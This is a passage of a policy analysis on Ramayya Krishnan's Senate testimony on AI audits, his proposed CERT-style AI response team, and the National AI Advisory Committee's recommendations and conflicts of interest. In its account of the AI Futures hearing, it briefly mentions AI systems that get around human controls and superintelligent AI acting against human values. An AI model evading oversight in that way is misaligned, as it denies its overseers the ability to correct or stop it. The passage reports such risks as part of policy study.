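Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the most direct criticism of audits in a letter to the subcommittee. He wrote that auditing an algorithm is unlike auditing a ledger, "where the numbers either add up or don't", because there is no scientifically correct amount of privacy or safety. He also argued that mandatory audits would give opponents of AI several chances to delay it, and that many audits would be out of date before they were finished because companies update some systems every week or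 even every day.

Thierer is right that fairness is partly a matter of judgment. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether the nursing software should recommend equal shares of older and younger applicants or have the same error rate for both groups. But other parts of the audit have definite answers, such as whether the vendor had permission to use the 200,000 applications and how often the software makes mistakes on a fixed set of tests. The objection about updates is harder to answer. Krishnan called for standards for continuous monitoring but did not say which changes would require a new report, a gap that remains in the center's later memorandum.

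Cruz feared that impact assessments would grow like federal environmental reviews, which he said average more than 600 pages and take four and a half years. Espinel replied that Congress could limit them to a short list of questions. Krishnan's audits would probably cost more than Espinel's internal assessments, but he did not estimate how much more.

### A response team for AI failures

Krishnan accepted that some failures would appear only after deployment, so he proposed an AI lead response team (ALRT) modeled on the computer emergency response team (CERT). In November 1988, the Morris worm, a program that copied itself between machines, disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. In response, the Defense Department's research agency had Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute set up CERT. Its staff collect reports of security flaws, work with software makers on repairs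 and warn other users.

ALRT would do the same for AI. According to Krishnan, it would connect vendors with the organizations and people who use their systems, catalog incidents and vulnerabilities, test models and recommend solutions. It would serve companies, civilian agencies and the military, and handle classified work on threats such as chemical and biological weapons. Public databases of AI incidents already existed, but Krishnan argued that a permanent institution was necessary.

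Suppose the vendor of the nursing software updates it a year after the audit, and the new version ranks foreign-trained nurses too low. One hospital notices and tells ALRT. The team reproduces the fault and finds that 40 other hospitals use the same version. It advises all the hospitals to stop relying on the rankings while it works with the vendor on a correction. Without such a team, each hospital would have to discover the problem itself, and some never would.

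All this depends on the first hospital reporting the fault, which it might not do, since a report could help rejected applicants sue. Krishnan did not say whether reporting would be compulsory, whether ALRT could order a vendor to withdraw a product, or what the team would cost. AI faults can also be harder to repair than ordinary software flaws. A programmer can often fix a coding error in a few lines, but retraining a model to treat foreign qualifications fairly may also change its other rankings.

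When Cantwell asked during the hearing about international cooperation on deepfakes, Krishnan suggested that a team like CERT could also track deepfakes, including unlabeled ones, across borders. One organization would then be responsible for biased hiring software, fake videos and biological weapons, a broader job than CERT started with and one that requires experts in very different fields.

Krishnan asked Congress to set up ALRT quickly through existing federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which are government-sponsored laboratories run by outside organizations. In his opening remarks, he named the Software Engineering Institute, an FFRDC run by Carnegie Mellon, and MITRE, a nonprofit that runs several FFRDCs. He should have disclosed that his own university stood to gain, but neither those remarks nor his written statement mentioned it.

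The suggestion was still sensible. The institute had about 35 years of experience with CERT and already worked for the Defense Department, while a new agency would have had to recruit all its experts. Congress could have dealt with the conflict of interest by inviting MITRE and others to compete for the work.

In November 2023, without waiting for Congress, the Software Engineering Institute announced an AI Security Incident Response Team, which handles attacks on AI systems and security flaws in them. The team covers an important part of what Krishnan wanted, but the nursing software would probably fall outside its work because nobody attacked it. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a center with a similarly narrow focus, led by the Department of Homeland Security, where companies and agencies would share information about AI security threats.

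### A new agency, skills and jobs data

Krishnan went further in his written answers to the Senate Commerce Committee than in his four requests. Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, had asked whether dividing AI regulation among many agencies was the best approach. Krishnan thought existing regulators should keep control of AI in their own fields and get more money and expertise. He also wanted a new agency or commission to coordinate AI policy with other countries. Cruz had already listed a new AI regulator among the proposals he considered extremely onerous.

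Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, believed that existing law would address the vast majority of concerns about AI, but that the government lacked people who understood the technology well enough to apply the law. Krishnan agreed, and proposed paying for students' AI education in return for public service. His proposal resembles the accountability brief's plan for researchers with federal grants to spend time helping agencies, but it would bring in younger people and probably keep them longer.

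Two ideas from the hearing reappear in the center's transition memorandum. Cantwell called for something "as grand as the GI Bill" to prepare workers for AI, more than a year before the center published its own version. The comparison was already in use in the Senate, so a later politician who makes it may not have gotten it from the Block Center. Krishnan raised the other idea, combining federal employment statistics with companies' data, in a written answer to Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. He cautioned that the companies' data do not represent all workers.

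### Ghani on buying AI

Two days after Krishnan's hearing, Ghani testified to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee about how the government buys AI. He had spoken to a House task force in February 2020 about bias in financial services, where a lender's software can turn down people who would have repaid their loans. The Senate hearing was about public agencies, which, unlike lenders, may have to serve everyone.

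Ghani wanted agencies to audit the values behind a system, how its developers built it, and how people use it. Any of these can go wrong on its own. For example, a city might buy software to choose which homes to inspect for lead paint. If the city asks for the most violations per inspector, the software may give too little priority to homes with small children, and better programming will not correct that choice. If the city does put children first, the developers may still train the software on old complaints, which tend to come from tenants who know how to complain. Even if the goal and the software are both sound, inspectors may ignore the list it produces.

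Krishnan's validation report would mostly cover the second of these problems. Ghani's approach requires more of the buyer, because a city has to decide what it wants before it can check whether a vendor has delivered it. Small agencies may not have anyone who can do this.

In June 2024, the committee's chair, Gary Peters of Michigan, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced a bill that would have required agencies to assess the risks of AI before buying and using it. It did not become law in that Congress. Ghani was one of several witnesses on the subject, so the bill is weak evidence of his influence.

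### The Senate roadmap of May 2024

In May 2024 two Democratic and two Republican senators, including Young, published a roadmap for AI legislation. The roadmap followed a series of closed forums with company executives, researchers, unions and civil rights groups. The first forum took place the day after Krishnan testified.

The roadmap touched on most of Krishnan's requests, usually in weaker terms. It encouraged Senate committees to consider whether developers should disclose more about their training data, and to consider incentives for companies to attach provenance information to content. It supported work on standards for AI audits and asked for a framework for deciding when the government should require testing before release. It also suggested exploring whether the country needs a center for sharing information about AI risks, its closest equivalent to ALRT.

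The roadmap imposed no duties, and a committee could follow its advice by considering an audit requirement and then rejecting it. Young had discussed the response team with Krishnan at the hearing, so at least one of the four senators knew of the idea. But the senators could easily have borrowed it from the information-sharing centers that already existed in banking, energy and other industries.

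In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) reported in September that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI than before, but that legislation might still take some time.

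## Krishnan on the National AI Advisory Committee

Krishnan told the senators in September 2023 that he was speaking "in my own capacity". He had good reason to say so, because he had been an official government adviser on AI since 2022, as a member of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC). A month after the hearing, NAIAC recommended a response team very similar to the one he had proposed.

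### How the committee works

Congress created NAIAC in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which was part of a defense bill. Its members advise the president and the National AI Initiative Office, which coordinates federal work on AI from the White House. The Commerce Department appointed the first 27 members in April 2022. Twelve worked for companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*. Most of the others came from universities and nonprofits. Espinel, who testified alongside Krishnan in the Senate, was also a member.

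Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Dean Appointed to National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* linked the appointment to Krishnan's work as faculty director of the Block Center. But Krishnan held the seat personally, and the center had no formal role on the committee.

Small working groups draft the papers, but NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024) does not let them send advice directly to the White House. The full committee must first discuss and agree on the advice, with a quorum of the members who have no conflict of interest in the matter. In May 2024 NAIAC had 23 members, so 12 would have been a quorum if nobody had a conflict. Members are unpaid. NIST provides the staff and spends about $750,000 a year on meetings, travel and other costs.

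NAIAC is purely advisory, and its charter does not require the president to follow its advice or even reply. In the committee's first year, the office that was supposed to use its advice was also short of staff. NAIAC's *Year 1 Report* (2023) pointed out that the National AI Initiative Office had been without a director since August 2022 and had relied for most of its existence on three full-time employees on loan from elsewhere in government.

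### Krishnan and the AI Futures group

Krishnan is on the committee's member lists from 2022, 2023 and 2024. In its first year, the committee had five working groups, and each member served on two. It then planned nine new groups, including one called AI Futures, according to NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Releases First Report*.

Krishnan chaired AI Futures, according to *Ramayya Krishnan explores AI's impact*, a February 2025 article in Lehigh University's student newspaper, The Brown and White. This may well be right, but the article is rather weak evidence on its own because it also wrongly describes NAIAC as a body that ensures the integrity of the intelligence community.

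NAIAC's *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023) is the paper most clearly connected to the group. It summarizes a hearing that AI Futures held in August 2023 with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Francesca Rossi. The risks it covers range from job losses and election interference to biological weapons and AI systems that get around human controls. The researchers' suggestions included licenses for some AI systems, "kill switches", and safety standards that high-risk products must meet before they go on sale.

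The last of these is close to Krishnan's plan for testing high-stakes systems before deployment. The paper also recommends either research to explain how models reach their decisions or careful "model validation studies". Even if nobody can explain why a model rejects a loan application, a lender can measure how often it rejects people who would have repaid. Krishnan's validation report is based on the same idea. But the paper names no authors, and NIST classifies it as "non-decisional", so the experts' suggestions are not formal recommendations from the committee.

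Three papers from May 2024, one on transparency in training data and two on AI in science and medicine, also cover subjects that interested Krishnan. The committee had held a public session on data transparency that February, five months after Krishnan asked the Senate for a training-data label. But the shared subjects don't show that Krishnan wrote any of the papers, and all three are best treated as the committee's collective work. The data paper is a record of proceedings, so it did not commit NAIAC to Krishnan's label.

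### The response team again

NAIAC's advice most resembles Krishnan's testimony in *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (2023). The committee proposed an AI Lead Rapid Response Team and, like Krishnan, abbreviated it to ALRT. It also used the same model, CERT, and nearly the same list of tasks. The paper lists no authors, but Krishnan probably contributed to it, since it matches his testimony so closely and appeared only a month after the hearing.

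In the committee's more detailed version, the Commerce Department would lead a group of agencies that jointly sponsor the team, with support from the Defense or Energy Department. The committee also added risks that no single company can see, such as AI's effect on the stability of financial markets. For example, if many banks used similar trading models, the models might all sell at once, even though each bank had tested its own and found nothing wrong.

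In November 2023 the committee recommended a pilot system for reporting harm from AI after its release. Developers, organizations that deploy AI and ordinary users could all file reports, according to NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024). This would partly fix a weakness in the plan Krishnan gave the Senate, which depended on organizations reporting faults that might embarrass them. For example, a nurse rejected for a hospital job could report the hiring software even if the hospital didn't, provided she knew that software had ranked her.

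On other subjects, NAIAC was more cautious than Krishnan. It recommended that the government encourage voluntary risk assessments for generative AI models that are already widely available. A month earlier, Krishnan had asked senators to make outside audits of high-stakes systems mandatory for companies. The two proposals cover different groups of systems.

### The NIST framework, NAIRR and credit for policy

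In its first report, NAIAC recommended an executive order directing at least three agencies to try the AI Risk Management Framework and describe the results within a year. The White House would then decide whether to extend it. Four months later, Krishnan asked Congress to make every agency use the framework. His proposal would have been faster, but the committee's trial would have produced evidence of how well the framework works.

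The first report also supported NAIRR, partly to open AI research to students, nonprofits and small businesses. The Block Center's transition memorandum later cited this support. Another recommendation, for better federal labor market data, resembles what Krishnan told Senator Klobuchar.

President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI in October 2023. NAIAC matched the order to its own recommendations one by one in its second-year report, under the heading "Adoptions to date". The list includes the framework, NAIRR, chief AI officers in federal agencies and a White House council on AI.

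This list probably overstates the committee's influence. The order's section on NAIRR cites the recommendations of a separate NAIRR task force, which had published its plan four months before NAIAC endorsed it. The committee also said that the White House had implemented its advice to set up an AI Safety Institute inside NIST. But NIST launched the institute in November 2023, and NAIAC's recommendation is from December. By then the useful question was how much money the institute would get, and the committee pressed for prompt funding in *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023).

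President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. NAIRR survived, but any advice that depended only on the order lost its legal basis.

### Four members who wanted more

The main text of the first report presents the full committee's consensus, but a separate section contains members' own views. In that section, four members argued for an approach based on rights, including workers' rights and workers' participation in decisions about AI.

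The disagreement matters because NIST's framework is about managing risk, which can include accepting some of it. Suppose an agency's software approves benefit claims twice as fast as its staff but wrongly rejects more disabled people. An agency that thinks only about risk might reduce the error rate and keep the software, judging that the time saved justifies the remaining errors. On a rights-based view, discrimination against disabled claimants is unlawful however much time the software saves, so the agency has to fix the software or stop using it.

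The four members made some progress in October 2023, when the full committee recommended that agencies follow the framework in a "rights-respecting" way. Agencies would ensure that AI cannot be used to violate civil rights, define algorithmic discrimination within their own fields and build the technical skill to act against it. This brought the two approaches closer without replacing the framework. Krishnan's requests to the Senate relied more on standards and audits than on new rights for individuals.

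### Existential risk and AI safety

In the same month, the committee published a two-sentence statement, *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023). Existential risk here means the possibility of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. According to the statement, arguments about this risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks", or crowd out discussion of AI's benefits. The statement names no author or working group, so there is no basis for attributing it to Krishnan in particular.

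The committee was setting priorities and did not call existential risk unlikely or unimportant. But its statement is too short to help much with setting priorities. An official dividing a research budget between biased hiring software and the control of very powerful AI would learn only that the first should get some of the money. The AI Futures paper is more informative. It lists superintelligent AI that acts against human values as a possible long-term risk and reports that experts disagree about how likely such risks are and when they might arise.

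The law also requires NAIAC to advise on progress toward artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at a very wide range of tasks. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, drew the committee's attention to this duty in its *NAIAC Public Comment* (October 2023).

In *AI Safety* (2024), NAIAC advised the AI Safety Institute to cover both present and future harms, and both simple decision software and the most advanced models. It also wanted the institute to look beyond the model itself, citing research that found 86% of evaluations of generative AI measured what a system could do, not how people used it or how it affected society. A chatbot that answers 95% of tax questions correctly might do well on a test of capability, but a test of how people use it might show that they trust it so much that they never notice the wrong answers. The committee asked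 for more federal money to develop tests of use and societal effects.

Krishnan was not among the six members named as contributors. Hoda Heidari, another Block Center affiliate, had more visible influence on the paper. The committee based its findings on two expert panels held in March 2024, and she spoke at one of them. The committee also cited a paper she co-wrote when it concluded that red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, had no agreed best practices or standards for disclosing results. That citation, in a footnote, is better evidence of influence than a similarity between two proposals.

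### Advice for a new president

On 28 January 2025, eight days after Trump returned to office, the committee approved a draft report for the new administration. NAIAC's *Draft Agenda* (2025) set aside 50 minutes of an online meeting to discuss and vote on it. The draft covers ten areas, including jobs, education, health, science and law enforcement.

The committee's members clearly wanted to appeal to Trump. They supported their proposals with orders from his first term and wrongly wrote that he had signed the law creating NAIAC in December 2019. He vetoed the defense bill that contained it, for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021.

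Several proposals continued the committee's earlier work. NAIAC asked for more money for the NAIRR pilot, NIST and the AI Safety Institute. It again called for the National AI Initiative Office to be fully staffed, nearly two years after complaining about vacancies there. It also proposed that the Education Department and NIST write a "profile" of the AI Risk Management Framework for schools, the kind of adaptation Krishnan had recommended to the Senate.

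The draft also proposed a shared system, modeled on FedRAMP, for testing the AI that federal agencies use. Under FedRAMP, a company has the security of its cloud service checked once, and many agencies can then rely on the result. A similar system for AI would save small agencies a lot of work. But AI tests are harder to reuse than security checks. A model that summarizes veterans' letters well may be poor at spotting fraud, so agencies would still need some tests of their own.

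Another idea, also in the transition memorandum, was a "GI Bill" for AI skills, but Trooper Sanders, not Krishnan, chaired the committee's work on jobs. FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* reported it was unclear how receptive Trump would be.

After the Commerce Department replaced the AI Safety Institute in 2025, NIST also removed "safety" from the name of the institute's partner consortium, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in 2026.

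### The committee since January 2025

NAIAC still formally exists but shows little sign of activity. NIST asked for nominations in April 2025 and was still accepting them when it updated its page *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* on 22 July 2026. The page lists no scheduled meetings, although the charter calls for at least two a year. The committee does not appear to have published any advice since the January 2025 draft.

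NIST now provides the committee's member list only on request. Krishnan's three-year term would have ended in spring 2025 unless the commerce secretary renewed it, and his current status is not public.

The Trump administration has ended or suspended more than 100 federal advisory committees, according to NPR's *Trump cuts target federal advisory boards* (2026). NAIAC is harder to abolish than most because Congress required it in a 2020 law, and its charter runs until September 2028 unless it is terminated sooner. But the commerce secretary chooses the members and can remove them, so the administration can leave the committee idle without abolishing it. NIST says members may be asked about topics in the AI Action Plan, which would give them a role in carrying out a policy the White House has already chosen. Congress may also change the committee's role. In January 2026 the House Science Committee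 held a hearing to prepare to renew the 2020 law.

### The measurement center and conflicts of interest

In September 2024, while Krishnan was on the committee, NIST awarded Carnegie Mellon $6 million to set up AIMSEC, the AI measurement center he leads. Its researchers work with NIST on better ways to test and evaluate modern AI systems. Krishnan's audits would need such methods. Before an auditor can certify software that summarizes medical records, for example, someone has to decide how many records to test, which omissions count as serious and how to compare the software with a doctor.

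NAIAC does not award grants, and there is no evidence that it had any part in this one. Still, the committee had repeatedly asked for more money for NIST's AI work, and one of its members worked for a university that received NIST funding. NIST also provides the committee's staff.

The rules depend on how the government classifies a member. Under the charter, people appointed for their own expertise, as professors usually are, serve as special government employees. They must take ethics training and file a confidential financial disclosure every year. People appointed to speak for a particular interest serve as representatives. Under the charter, a NIST official tells each member which category applies, and the document does not list Krishnan's.

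Federal law bars special government employees from working on a specific matter that would affect their outside employer's finances. An ethics regulation makes an exception for members of advisory committees when the advice is general and would affect the employer only as one of many similar organizations. The exception would normally cover advice to give NIST a larger budget, because any university could compete for the money, but not advice to award a contract to Carnegie Mellon.

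The ALRT recommendation is a harder case. The committee did not say who should run the team, but it preferred an existing FFRDC, praised how CERT had started at the Software Engineering Institute and saw advantages in a secure site near leading universities. Carnegie Mellon's institute fits that description very well, though other FFRDCs could have competed. The exception may have covered Krishnan's participation, but the published recommendation does not mention that a member's employer might benefit and does not record who voted or abstained.
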